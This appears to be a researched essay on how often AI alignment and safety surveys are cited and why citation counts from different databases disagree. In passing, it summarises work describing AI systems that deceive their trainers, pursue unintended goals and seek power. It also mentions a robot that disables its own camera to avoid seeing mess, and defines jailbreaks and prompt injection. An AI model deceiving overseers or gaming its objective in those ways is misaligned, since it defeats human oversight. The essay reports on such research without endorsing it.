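# Citation impact of AI alignment and safety surveys

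## Broad surveys of AI safety and how their citations are counted

AI alignment is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. AI safety is the wider effort to keep those systems from doing harm, whatever the cause. The literature has grown fast. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, covered what they called an emerging field in about twenty pages. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Shi, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Safety*, used more than ninety pages to cover only large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

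Broad surveys like these are among the field's most cited papers, but a high citation count is less reliable evidence that a survey shaped later research than people often assume. The count is the number of documents that a particular database has matched to the paper as of a particular date, and databases match documents differently. Authors also cite papers for more than one reason.

Surveys define alignment and safety differently. In *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) take alignment to mean making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, use a weaker definition: a system is aligned when it is "trying" to do what its developer intends, even if it fails through lack of ability. They call a system safe to the extent that it is unlikely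 to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. Shi and colleagues also count intended harm, so their definition of safety covers misuse, but they classify defending models against hacking and data breaches as security. The wider a survey's subject, the larger its citing pool, meaning the later papers that could plausibly have cited it.

### Surveys, agendas and position papers

A broad survey mainly reviews and organises research across several areas of alignment or safety. A clear example is the survey by Ji and colleagues, which divides the field into forward alignment (training systems to be aligned) and backward alignment (gathering evidence about how aligned a system is and governing it accordingly). Under these headings, it reviews learning from feedback, learning under distribution shift (conditions unlike the training data), assurance and governance. Ji and colleagues also run a companion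 website and promised to keep updating the text, which had reached its fourth version by February 2024.

A research agenda paper mainly proposes problems for other people to solve, even if it also reviews literature. The standard example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which uses an imaginary cleaning robot to explain five problems and suggests experiments for each. These problems include how to stop the robot from knocking over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and how to stop it from disabling its own camera so that it sees no mess.

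Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) describe *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* as a position paper. They argue that AGI trained with current methods could learn to deceive its trainers and pursue goals nobody gave it.

The sample for the comparisons consists of nine papers treated as surveys and two agendas. Besides the works already named, it includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), an account of large-scale dangers for general readers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reviews RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) and *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) are conventional surveys. The second agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*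 (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), is presented as a roadmap for machine learning (ML) safety.

| Paper | First version | Type | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everitt and colleagues | May 2018 | Survey | AGI: how to think about it, forecasts, safety problems, design ideas, public policy |
| Ngo and colleagues | September 2022 | Position paper, treated as a survey | Deception, misaligned goals and power-seeking in future AGI |
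| Hendrycks and colleagues | June 2023 | Survey of risks | Malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents, rogue AI |
| Casper and colleagues | July 2023 | Survey of one technique | Flaws of RLHF, complements to it, disclosure standards |
| Shen and colleagues | September 2023 | Survey | LLM alignment methods, interpretability, attacks, evaluation |
| Ji and colleagues | October 2023 | Survey | Alignment training, assurance and governance for AI in general |
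| Anwar and colleagues | April 2024 | Agenda by its own account, treated as a survey | 18 challenges and over 200 research questions on LLMs |
| Shi and colleagues | December 2024 | Survey | LLM value misalignment, attacks, misuse, autonomy; also agents, interpretability, company roadmaps, governance |
| Ma and colleagues | February 2025 | Survey | Safety of large models, from vision models to agents |
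| Amodei and colleagues | June 2016 | Agenda | Five problems about accidents in machine learning |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | September 2021 | Agenda | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety |

Several of these labels are open to dispute, especially the one for Anwar and colleagues' paper. They call it an agenda and say they "do not attempt a comprehensive survey of any area". Its main purpose is to help new researchers pick a question, each roughly the size of a dissertation, which makes it an agenda under the definition above. It could still be counted as a survey because it gives background and related work for every challenge, over about a hundred pages. A finding that surveys collect more citations than agendas should hold under either classification, and would be weak if it didn't.

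The case for including the paper by Ngo and colleagues in the sample is weaker still, because it reviews evidence mainly to support an argument. Casper and colleagues survey one technique thoroughly, and their paper is broad only in its later parts, which cover other safety methods and what companies should disclose. The 2023 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues organises dangers more than research. They wrote it for a wide audience and included illustrative stories, although they too call it a "survey".

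The agendas are also partly surveys. Amodei and colleagues discuss earlier work at length, especially on safe exploration (how a system can learn by trial and error without causing a disaster) and distribution shift. But there is some outside support for calling their paper an agenda, since Everitt and colleagues listed it under "research agendas and problem collections" two years after it appeared.

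Shi and colleagues describe the surveys by Ji and by Shen as reviews of alignment methods and the 2023 Hendrycks paper as a treatment of catastrophic risks, all of them narrower than their own survey. This is weak evidence about the scope of the older papers, because anyone introducing a new survey has a motive to describe earlier ones as narrower.

Some of the eleven papers share authors, so they are not independent cases. Seven of the thirteen people who wrote the Shi survey had already co-written the Shen survey, which the Shi survey cites. Seven people co-wrote both the Casper and Anwar papers, and Dan Hendrycks is the lead author of two of the eleven. Self-citations count toward a survey's total in the same way as citations by other people.

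### From a reference to a counted citation

After a researcher posts a paper that cites one of these surveys, four things have to happen before the survey's citation count goes up.

The database has to find the new paper. Some databases use crawlers, programs that search websites for scholarly documents. Others rely on records that publishers send, so they may miss a paper that appears only on a conference website, which a crawler could find.

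Then the database needs the reference list in a usable form. Publishers sometimes supply it with author, title and year in separate fields. Otherwise software has to extract the list from a PDF and infer where each reference begins and ends, and which words are the title.

The third step is to match each reference to a record of the cited work. This is easy when the reference includes a DOI, a permanent identifier registered for a document. Without one, the software compares titles, names and years, all of which can mislead. Casper and colleagues cite a "Ji et al., 2023" and a "Shen et al., 2023", but these are not the Ji and Shen surveys in the sample, which came out after the Casper paper. The first is about models producing false information, and the second is about attacks on models. The Ngo paper dates from 2022, but Anwar and colleagues cite it as a work of 2023 and Ji and colleagues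 as one of 2024. Ngo and colleagues kept revising the paper, so it also cites work from 2023.

Some references match nothing, because the database has no record of the cited work. *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex* is one of several studies to measure how often this happens; in full, it is *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2024). It separates source references, which point to a work that the database also holds, from non-source references, which do not. The internal coverage of a set of papers is the share of source references among all their references:

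$$\text{internal coverage} = \frac{\text{source references}}{\text{all references}}$$

If a set of papers contains 5,000 references and the database holds the cited work for 2,000 of them, internal coverage is 40%. The other 3,000 references don't add to the citation count of any indexed work.

Last, the database has to merge duplicates. A survey in this field typically exists as a preprint (a version posted before or without journal review) in several revisions, and perhaps also as a journal or conference paper. If the database keeps two entries for it, the survey has a split record, with its citations divided between them. Everitt and colleagues took the sensible precaution of adding a first-page footnote with a citation for readers to use, which includes both the conference and the preprint number.

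Ma and colleagues posted *Safety at Scale* in February 2025 and published it in the journal *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*. By April 2026 it had reached a sixth version, with agents added to the title. In August 2026, the reference list of *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) appeared to include the survey twice. Reference 63 gives Yu-Gang Jiang as first author, a title without the word "agent", and a different journal, *SuperIntelligence*. Reference 81 gives Xingjun Ma as first author and the newer title. These look like two forms of one survey, but a program has to determine that from entries with different first authors, titles and venues.

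Put formally, if $D$ is the set of documents in a database and $s$ is a record of a survey, the count is

$$C_D(s) = \left|\{\, d \in D : \text{at least one reference in } d \text{ matches } s \,\}\right|$$

A paper adds one to a survey's citation count whether it discusses the survey on every page or mentions it once in a string of ten names. If a paper has two references to the same survey, it adds one citation if the database has merged the survey's records, and one to each record if it hasn't.

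Losses at successive steps compound. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 papers cite a survey, if a database holds 90% of them, extracts 95% of the relevant references and matches 90% of those, it reports about 770 citations. Duplicate records of citing papers can inflate the count, because a paper held as both a preprint and a conference paper can count twice, so a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate.

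### What the four databases hold

Google Scholar is a search engine for academic writing. Semantic Scholar comes from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAlex is a non-profit catalogue with open data. Crossref is a registry through which publishers obtain DOIs and deposit information about what they publish.

| Database | Where records and references come from | Works held |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Crawling of publisher sites, repositories and personal pages | 389 million |
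| Semantic Scholar | Crawling of open-access papers, plus agreements with publishers | About 200 million |
| OpenAlex | Crossref, arXiv, PubMed Central and the archive of Microsoft's former academic database, among others | 263 million |
| Crossref | Deposits by member publishers | 166 million |

The totals for Google Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref come from a comparison chart by OpenAlex, which has an interest in comparing well. The chart lists 2.5 billion citations for OpenAlex and a question mark for Google Scholar. The account of how Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex gather their records comes from IntuitionLabs, a vendor's blog. It is not a strong source, but its account fits the two projects' aims.

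Crossref's citation count for a broad AI safety survey is best read as a minimum, because it can leave out citations to the preprint. arXiv, the preprint server where most AI research first appears, gets its DOIs from DataCite rather than Crossref, as the arXiv page for Shen and colleagues shows. A survey that exists only on arXiv therefore has no Crossref DOI, so Crossref has no count for it. Once a journal publishes the survey, Crossref can count citations to the journal version, but that count may still leave out references to the preprint.

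Google Scholar tends to find the most citations. It found the most overall when Martín-Martín and colleagues (2021) used several databases to trace about 3.1 million citations to some 2,500 documents from 2006. In *Comparing conventional and alternative mechanisms of discovering and accessing the scientific literature*, Walters (2025) searched fifteen tools for 875 known documents and found that Google Scholar, OpenAlex and one university's library search were the most comprehensive sources of bibliographic information.

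That is partly reassuring about OpenAlex. Walters drew his documents from chemistry, materials science, cardiology, public health, economics, education and psychology, but not from computer science, which relies much more on preprints and conference papers. His fifteen tools did not include Semantic Scholar or Crossref. His test also covers only the first of the four steps, and a database that holds a paper may still record its reference list incorrectly.

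Researchers have studied the quality of Semantic Scholar's data far less than that of Crossref or OpenAlex, according to *Is Semantic Scholar suitable for enriching references in OpenAlex*, from the German university library SUB Göttingen. The library compared the number of references in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, but only for journal articles and reviews, which again leaves out most of the papers that cite an AI safety survey.

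All of these figures change over time. The abstract of the OpenAlex coverage study, reproduced in infoDOCKET's *Reference Coverage Analysis of OpenAlex Compared to Web of Science and Scopus* (2025), describes OpenAlex as rapidly evolving. A survey's count there can rise or fall because somebody improved the matching, even when no new paper has cited it. Two counts are comparable only if they come from the same database at about the same date.

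### Why authors cite

Sociologists of science have given two conflicting answers to what a citation count would mean, even if the database made no errors in producing it.

In Robert Merton's older account of citation, scientists make their findings public and receive recognition in return. Later authors give that recognition by citing the work they use, which also directs readers to the source. If authors follow this norm reasonably well, citations form a somewhat noisy record of intellectual influence.

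Nigel Gilbert argued instead, in *Referencing as Persuasion* (1977), that authors can help convince readers their work is sound and worth their time by citing papers those readers already regard as important and correct. On this view, a high citation count shows that a paper has become respectable to cite, whether or not the people citing it learned anything from it.

Lutz Bornmann and Hans-Dieter Daniel reviewed some thirty empirical studies of citing behaviour in *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2008). They concluded that scientists cite to acknowledge intellectual debts but also for other reasons, some of them not scientific. They also thought the studies varied too widely in design for their results to be very reliable.

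Surveys are awkward for Merton's account because a finding seldom originates in a survey, so a strict reading of the norm would require citing the original paper. An author who cites a survey for the claim that RLHF has flaws is saving space or pointing the reader to a convenient summary. Gilbert's account easily explains such citations, since readers will accept a well-known survey with "comprehensive" in its title as backing for a general statement.

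Ngo and colleagues cite four works together to support their remark that a desire to avoid large-scale risks from AGI motivates much alignment research, and the remark would stand if any one of the citations were removed. Three of the four works, the Amodei agenda and both Hendrycks papers, are in the sample.

Other citing papers seem to rely on the work they cite. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether different safety techniques tend to fail together, and it uses the category of forward alignment from Ji and colleagues to choose the techniques. Without that category, it would need another way to choose them. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) goes further. It combines the distinction between forward and backward alignment with one of its own, and bases its argument on the four resulting categories.

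*A Statistical Case* borrows the term "backward alignment" from Ji and colleagues but changes much of its meaning. Ji and colleagues use it to mean gathering evidence about a system and governing it, whereas *A Statistical Case* uses it to mean changing the parameters of a trained model during or after deployment. Neither example establishes that the survey changed what anyone worked on, since both teams might well have studied the same techniques under another name.

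## Database records: which surveys are cited most

The counts below cover only two of the eleven papers in the sample, and the count for one of those is almost certainly wrong, so they can't show which survey is cited most. They do show how much the figures for a single survey can differ.

| Paper | Citations | Source of the count | Date of the count | Citations per month since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
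| Ji and colleagues, arXiv version | 331 | Longterm Wiki | April 2026 | About 11 |
| Ji and colleagues | 166 | Another website | | |
| Ji and colleagues | 134 | Another website | | |
| Ji and colleagues, journal version | 26 | Crossref | 5 June 2026 | |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | 0 | Longterm Wiki | | |

Longterm Wiki takes its citation data from elsewhere. The source is probably Semantic Scholar, since the wiki's entries use its label "influential" to distinguish some citations. None of the five counts is known to come from Google Scholar, which would probably give higher numbers.

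The monthly rate in the top row is 331 citations divided by the roughly 30 months between the survey's release and April 2026. The citation counts of 166 and 134 are undated, so a monthly rate can't be calculated for them.

### Four counts for one survey

Ji and colleagues posted their survey on 30 October 2023 and had revised it five times by April 2025. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* then published a 38-page version, which dblp, a computer science bibliography, dates to 2026. By then the title had changed from "AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" to "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey".

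The second version is also dated three years later and lists more authors, with 25 people named in its arXiv record and 29 in dblp. A matching program that requires an exact title will keep two records, while one that accepts near matches may merge different surveys, since many titles in this field contain both "alignment" and "survey".

Crossref's count of 26 covers only citations of the journal version, since the arXiv version has a DataCite DOI. It also leaves out citations from papers that exist only on arXiv, whichever version they cite. The journal version is also new, so researchers who read the survey in 2023 or 2024 cited the version available then, and few people update the references in a finished paper.

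The 26 is a count of something much narrower than the 331, not a low estimate of the same quantity. Dividing it by the 31 months since the survey first appeared would give a misleading rate of less than one citation a month.

How much could the split itself matter? Suppose a database holds two records for the survey, and let $A$ be the set of papers matched to the arXiv version and $B$ the set matched to the journal version. The number of papers that cite the survey in either form is

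$$|A \cup B| = |A| + |B| - |A \cap B|$$

The last term removes papers that appear in both sets. If the two sets had 331 and 26 members, the total would lie between 331 and 357, depending on the overlap, so merging the records would add at most 8%. This is only a rough guide, because the two counts come from different databases. Semantic Scholar may find more than 26 citations to the journal version, and it may already have merged the two versions. The split explains Crossref's low figure much better than it explains why one website shows 134 and another 331.

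Old copies could account for that gap. Many websites fetch a citation count once and then go on showing it. If the survey had gained citations at a steady 11 a month, it would have passed 134 in about November 2024 and 166 around the end of January 2025. A steady rate is unlikely, though, because the citing pool was growing. If the monthly rate had instead risen in a straight line from zero, the total after $t$ months would be

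$$C(t) = 331 \left(\frac{t}{30}\right)^2$$

and the survey would have reached 134 in about June 2025 and 166 in about August 2025. On either assumption, both figures could once have been correct and simply be between eight months and a year and a half older than the 331.

Differences in coverage could produce the same numbers. A database that found only 40% of the citations in the wiki's count would show about 134 on the same day, and one that found half would show about 166. A database that handles preprints badly could miss that many. An old copy seems the simpler explanation, since it requires only that nobody refreshed a web page, but we can't tell which is right from the totals alone.

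The list of citing papers behind each total could show whether the count is old or the database has poor coverage. If the newest paper on the list behind the count of 134 citations dates from 2024 or 2025, the count is old. If the list runs up to spring 2026 but has gaps throughout, the database has poor coverage.

The count of 331 is the most useful of the four figures because it has an approximate date and refers to the version that most people will have cited. It is still second-hand, and a merged record could change it by several percent. At this level, a difference of only 20 or 30 citations is too small to rank one survey above another.

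### An impossible zero

Longterm Wiki's entry for *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists 0 citations but 21 influential citations, and has astrophysics as the paper's subject.

The agenda can't have 21 highly influential citations and zero citations in total, because Semantic Scholar selects the highly influential ones from all the citations it has found. The zero is wrong, since Ngo and colleagues, among others, cite the agenda. If the 21 is correct, the agenda has at least 21 citations.

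The likely cause is a matching error. Semantic Scholar may have attached the agenda to the wrong record, or the wiki may have requested the wrong one. A mix-up with an astrophysics paper would explain the category, but it wouldn't by itself explain the numbers, because no paper can have more influential citations than total citations. The entry may combine parts of two records, or the wiki's software may have displayed a zero when the total failed to load.

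A program that ranked papers using this entry would put the agenda last. The error would distort a comparison between surveys and agendas even more, because the sample contains only two agendas. If one is wrongly recorded as having no citations, the average for agendas falls to half of the other paper's count, and surveys could appear far ahead.

This error is easy to spot because the result is absurd. But if a database lost half of a paper's 300 citations, the entry would look normal.

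### Whether 331 is a high count

SurveyBank, a dataset of 9,321 computer science surveys, gives some idea of how often surveys are usually cited. In its 2021 data, 17.8% of the surveys (about 1,660) had no citations and 5.3% (about 490) had more than 500. Some of the zeros may be matching failures like the one above.

With 331 citations, the survey by Ji and colleagues would fall in the broad middle group. But it had been out for only two and a half years, and a collection as large as SurveyBank must include many surveys that had been out longer. At 11 citations a month, the survey would pass 500 in the summer of 2027, less than four years after release. Reaching 500 has also become easier since 2021, because more papers that could cite a survey now appear each year. The survey seems well cited for its age, though SurveyBank's figures don't show how unusual it is.

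The survey by Ji and colleagues stands out more among AI safety papers in general, with about twelve times the average number of citations. The average AI safety article has 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article, according to *Still a drop in the bucket* by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research trends.

Other comparison groups give smaller multiples. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) compares papers that introduce safety tests for language models with other papers on language model safety. Those other papers average 47.8 citations, and the survey has about seven times as many. In ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics for 2019 to 2024, Carnegie Mellon University's 646 articles average 90.3 citations each, Stanford's average 71.1 and Tsinghua University's average 56.5. The survey's count is less than four times Carnegie Mellon's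 average.

All of these figures are means, and a few papers with thousands of citations can pull a mean far above what a typical paper receives. They also come from different collections and dates. The same survey can therefore appear to have four or twelve times the normal number of citations, depending on which papers one thinks it should be compared with.

The most cited work in alignment also includes papers of a quite different kind. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes four "canonical" papers as the starting point for a close reading of 94, choosing them by expert judgment and because each had more than 1,000 citations on Google Scholar:

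- *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017)
- *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021)
- *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022)
- *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022)

All four papers report experiments on training AI systems and are not surveys. People who build such systems have an obvious reason to cite them. Their counts aren't directly comparable with the survey's 331, because all four papers are older and Google Scholar tends to report higher counts. The comparison still suggests that broad surveys face strong competition among the field's most cited papers. Whether these papers belong in the same ranking as the surveys depends on what counts as alignment research, which people have disagreed about for years.

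### Who decides what is on the list

ETO had to write its own definition of AI safety research before it could count papers, because the field has no authoritative journal, the main repositories have no single category for it, and researchers don't agree on what belongs in it.

The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database shows how much the definition matters. Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released it in December 2020 to help donors judge research organisations and to give later reviewers something to build on. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. They aimed for near-complete coverage of papers produced since 2016 by safety-focused organisations, about 360 items. The database also held about 570 other items, including older papers, blog posts and work from elsewhere, with much patchier coverage.

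Riedel and Deibel included a paper if concern about transformative AI had motivated it and if it told researchers something substantive about the problem. They excluded papers that people would probably have written anyway. They applied only a very low quality threshold because they had no practical way to judge the quality of hundreds of papers.

The database's compilers listed the most cited papers for each year from 2016 to 2020, and warned that the top of each list depended heavily on which papers they counted as safety research. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those on self-driving cars or on how neural networks work internally, have a wider audience, so if even a few are included, they dominate the ranking.

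A critic soon pointed out that the 2019 list included AugMix but omitted the paper that introduced the Common Corruptions test, which had four times as many citations and would have topped the list by a wide margin. Both papers had Dan Hendrycks as first author and studied how well image-recognition systems cope with altered images. Only AugMix had co-authors from DeepMind, one of the organisations whose output the database covered systematically. The critic thought such omissions would most affect PhD students working outside those organisations.

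The compilers accepted that they favoured safety organisations, explaining that they found papers mostly by asking those organisations and checking the reference lists of review articles. They added the missing paper and several others the critic had named. But they doubted that these belonged, because people might well have done the same work without transformative AI in mind, and they expected to remove them the following year. The critic replied that most of the listed DeepMind papers would fail the same test, and the compilers agreed that they would drop most of those too.

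A rule about motivation keeps the database from filling with papers that only happen to be useful for safety, but readers often can't tell what motivated a paper and may rely on the reputation of the organisation behind it instead. The critic preferred to include early work that opened a productive line of research. This approach gives more weight to results, but it takes an expert to recognise such work, and the compilers were running the database as a side project. A paper could enter the 2019 list at the top and drop off it a year later with no change in its citation count.

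If compilers look for papers in the reference lists of surveys, their ranking is also biased toward papers that surveys have already cited. They can't find a new paper this way until a later survey cites it.

Dates can also distort a ranking. The database dated a preprint by its first appearance, but changed the date when a journal or conference published the paper. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper available since at least 2017, counted as a 2020 paper. Under the same rule, the survey by Ji and colleagues would move from 2023 to 2026. Its 331 citations by April would then seem to have accumulated in about four months, at more than 80 a month instead of 11.

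The mix of topics matters too. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, papers that introduce tests have fewer citations on average and a lower citation density than other papers on language model safety. But they have the higher citation density among papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) and among those on prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). A study of only those two topics could therefore reach the opposite conclusion about which type of paper does better. The mix of topics could also distort a comparison between surveys and agendas, especially with only two agendas.

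One of the compilers also said that a paper's total citation count wasn't enough to establish its importance for safety, because he would need to know how often safety papers had cited it. The same applies to the 331. Research on language model safety is cited well outside computer science. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* records 110 links to law for its non-benchmark papers, and some to the arts and materials science. A legal scholar may cite a survey to explain what alignment means, but that citation isn't evidence that the survey affected work on alignment. A count limited to safety papers would be better evidence, but it would again require deciding which papers those are.

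### Research that the databases don't count

Much alignment research appears on web forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* maps the field with about 800 links. It drew on every arXiv paper about alignment, all Alignment Forum posts and a year's worth of Twitter, apparently because papers alone would not have been enough to describe the field.

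Citation databases mostly leave out forum posts, so a post that discusses a survey usually doesn't add to the survey's citation count. When a survey cites a forum post, the database usually has no record to match the reference to, so an influential post can appear to have no citations.

When Ji and colleagues announced their survey on LessWrong, they wrote that they had concentrated on academic references but had included some posts from LessWrong and other forums. They also asked readers to point out missing references. One reader replied by praising the survey's explanation of several ideas for scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard to check directly. The survey evidently helped this reader, but citation databases do not record that kind of use.

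Citations of the overview of catastrophic risks are even harder to count, because its content also exists in a forum version. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) presented it on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Catastrophic Risks from AI*, with a link to the arXiv paper. A later post that links to the forum version adds nothing to the paper's citation count. This is in effect another split record, but a database can't repair it by merging entries, because it never had an entry for the forum version.

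Leaving out forum posts can change whether the field seems to be growing. In the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, technical papers from safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while papers from all organisations fell from 92 to 82. When the compilers added web content, the total was higher in 2020 than in 2019. They were cautious about this result because they had collected blog posts haphazardly, a typical post contains less research than a typical paper, and they had probably not yet found some papers from 2020.

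Some research is never published, so databases can't include it. By 2020 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, had stopped publishing its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 items in the database were papers first released as preprints several years earlier. If its staff used a survey in unpublished work, the survey got no citation for it.

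Because of these gaps, the databases probably miss more of the discussion of the papers by Everitt and by Ngo than of the surveys by Shi and by Ma. The first two are about advanced AI that pursues its own goals, which has long interested forum writers. The other two cover attacks on existing models much more extensively, and researchers mostly write up that subject as conventional papers. But counting every forum link as a citation would be a poor remedy, since a link in a short comment would then count as much as a reference in a long paper.

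## Comparison over time: surveys before and after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four of the eleven papers in the sample came out before that, and seven came out afterward, when the field was growing very quickly. Timing could have raised their citation counts in two ways.

Growth in the number of papers on safety can raise every survey's citation count at once. If researchers write ten times as many safety papers, ten times as many reference lists could include a given survey, whether it dates from 2018 or 2023. There is also a first-mover effect, in which surveys that appear early in a boom become the usual ones to cite and stay ahead of equally good later surveys. This effect gives earlier surveys citations that later ones might have had.

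### Growth of the literature

The clearest yearly figures come from a 2026 study of three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The study used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by their titles and abstracts. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers.

| Year | Safety papers | Running total | Safety's share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
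| 2019 | 9 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 35 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 66 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 114 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 215 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 585 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 1,329 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 2,328 | 8.3% |

The yearly number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. The multiple is large partly because 2019 had only nine safety papers, and partly because the conferences accepted more than four times as many papers overall in 2026 (11,979) as in 2019 (2,701). Safety's share of accepted papers rose about 25-fold.

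This growth began before ChatGPT. The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose about fivefold from 2019 to 2022, then more than fifteenfold from 2022 to 2025. Studies that used other methods also found growth well before ChatGPT. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched three databases for papers up to 2019 and found a marked increase from 2015. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) found growth from 2016 in a set of mostly peer-reviewed papers.

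ETO, the Georgetown project, reports much larger totals and slower growth. *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. The next edition counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Yearly output roughly quadrupled over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023. In ETO's data for 2019 to 2024, American organisations contributed to 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

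The totals differ mainly because the two projects define safety differently. ETO counts research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real-world use with few harmful side effects, including work on explainability, bias and robustness to noisy data as well as alignment. The conference study uses a narrower class for risks from frontier systems and misalignment, and puts fairness and general reliability in other classes. A paper on racial bias in a credit-scoring system would therefore count for ETO but probably not for the conference study. ETO also draws on a far wider range of publications. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its figures cover public research with an English title or abstract and are estimates, because it uses a statistical model to assign articles to topics.

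Joining ETO's editions into one series would be a mistake, because subtracting one edition's total from the next would give a misleading figure for 2024. American organisations contributed to 30% of the 45,000 articles in the 2018–2023 edition, or about 13,500. The next edition replaces 2018 with 2024, so in a growing field the American total should have risen, but it fell to 11,829. ETO had improved its records of authors' affiliations in the meantime, as its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains, and changes to the data seem a likelier cause of the fall than a collapse in American research.

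Other definitions produce much smaller pools. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept 383 of 2,783 papers after reading them for relevance. They ran their searches on 1 November 2023, two days after Ji and colleagues posted their survey, so almost nothing in their set could have cited it. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers. Its compiler started with about 350 known safety papers, collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had the language model Claude pick out those clearly about safety.

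The last of these methods is a poor way to measure how often researchers cite surveys. The database includes papers because they cite well-known safety papers, and the starting list may well have included some of the surveys. Papers that cite no well-known work are missing, so the share citing a well-known survey will look higher than it is.

### Correcting for the pool

The simplest correction is to divide a survey's citations $C$ by the number of later papers $P$ that could have cited it:

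$$\text{citations per 100 later papers} = 100 \times \frac{C}{P}$$

In a hypothetical example, a recent survey has 300 citations and 10,000 papers have appeared since its release, which gives 3 citations per 100 papers. An older survey collected 150 citations while the field produced 2,000 papers, which gives 7.5 per 100. The recent survey has twice as many citations, but the older one was cited at two and a half times the rate per paper published.

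The numerator and denominator of a citation rate have to come from the same set of papers. Dividing the Ji survey's 331 citations by the 2,113 safety papers that the three conferences accepted from 2024 onwards gives nearly 16 per 100, but this figure is meaningless because many of the citations may come from workshop papers, preprints or work in other fields. The numerator should be the number of those 2,113 papers that cite the survey. The rate would still depend on the pool of papers, so a rate from ETO's broad pool can't be compared with one from the conferences.

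The conference figures are still useful for comparing how large a pool each paper in the sample has had.

| Paper | Released | Conference safety papers in later calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 2016 | At least 2,328 |
| Everitt and colleagues | 2018 | 2,328 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (agenda) | 2021 | 2,262 |
| Ngo and colleagues | 2022 | 2,214 |
| Hendrycks (risk overview), Casper, Shen, Ji, each with colleagues | 2023 | 2,113 |
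| Anwar, Shi, each with colleagues | 2024 | 1,743 |
| Ma and colleagues | 2025 | 999 |

Everitt and colleagues released their survey more than five years before Ji and colleagues released theirs. But the pool of safety conference papers that could cite the earlier survey is only about 10% larger, because very few were published in the years between.

This makes citations per month a bad measure for comparing papers of different ages. By April 2026, the Everitt survey had been out for about 95 months and the Ji survey for 30. If both had the same number of citations, the Everitt survey's monthly rate would be less than a third of the Ji survey's, even though their pools were nearly the same size. The extra years would matter more with ETO's broader pool, which grew more slowly.

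The correction assumes that citing authors are as likely to choose an old paper as a new one. But a boom also produces many more papers to cite, so an older survey has to compete with more alternatives to keep the same share of the pool. The average safety article had 33 citations in ETO's 2017–2022 edition and 28 in the next one. Much of the fall is probably due to young articles that have had little time to collect citations, though changes to the data may have contributed.

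### The first-mover effect

Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, calculated how large a citation advantage early papers should have. He started from a model by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. In the model, each new paper cites $m$ earlier papers on average. The chance that it cites a particular paper is proportional to $k + r$, where $k is the number of citations that paper already has and $r$ is a constant that gives uncited papers some chance of being cited.

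Papers with citations therefore attract more of them. If $t$ is a paper's place in the order of publication, from 0 for the start of the field to 1 for the newest paper, its expected number of citations is

$$\gamma(t) = r\left(t^{-\beta} - 1\right), \qquad \beta = \frac{m}{m+r}$$

The formula has no term for quality. Early papers get cited because authors need to cite something and have few options, and those early citations then attract more.

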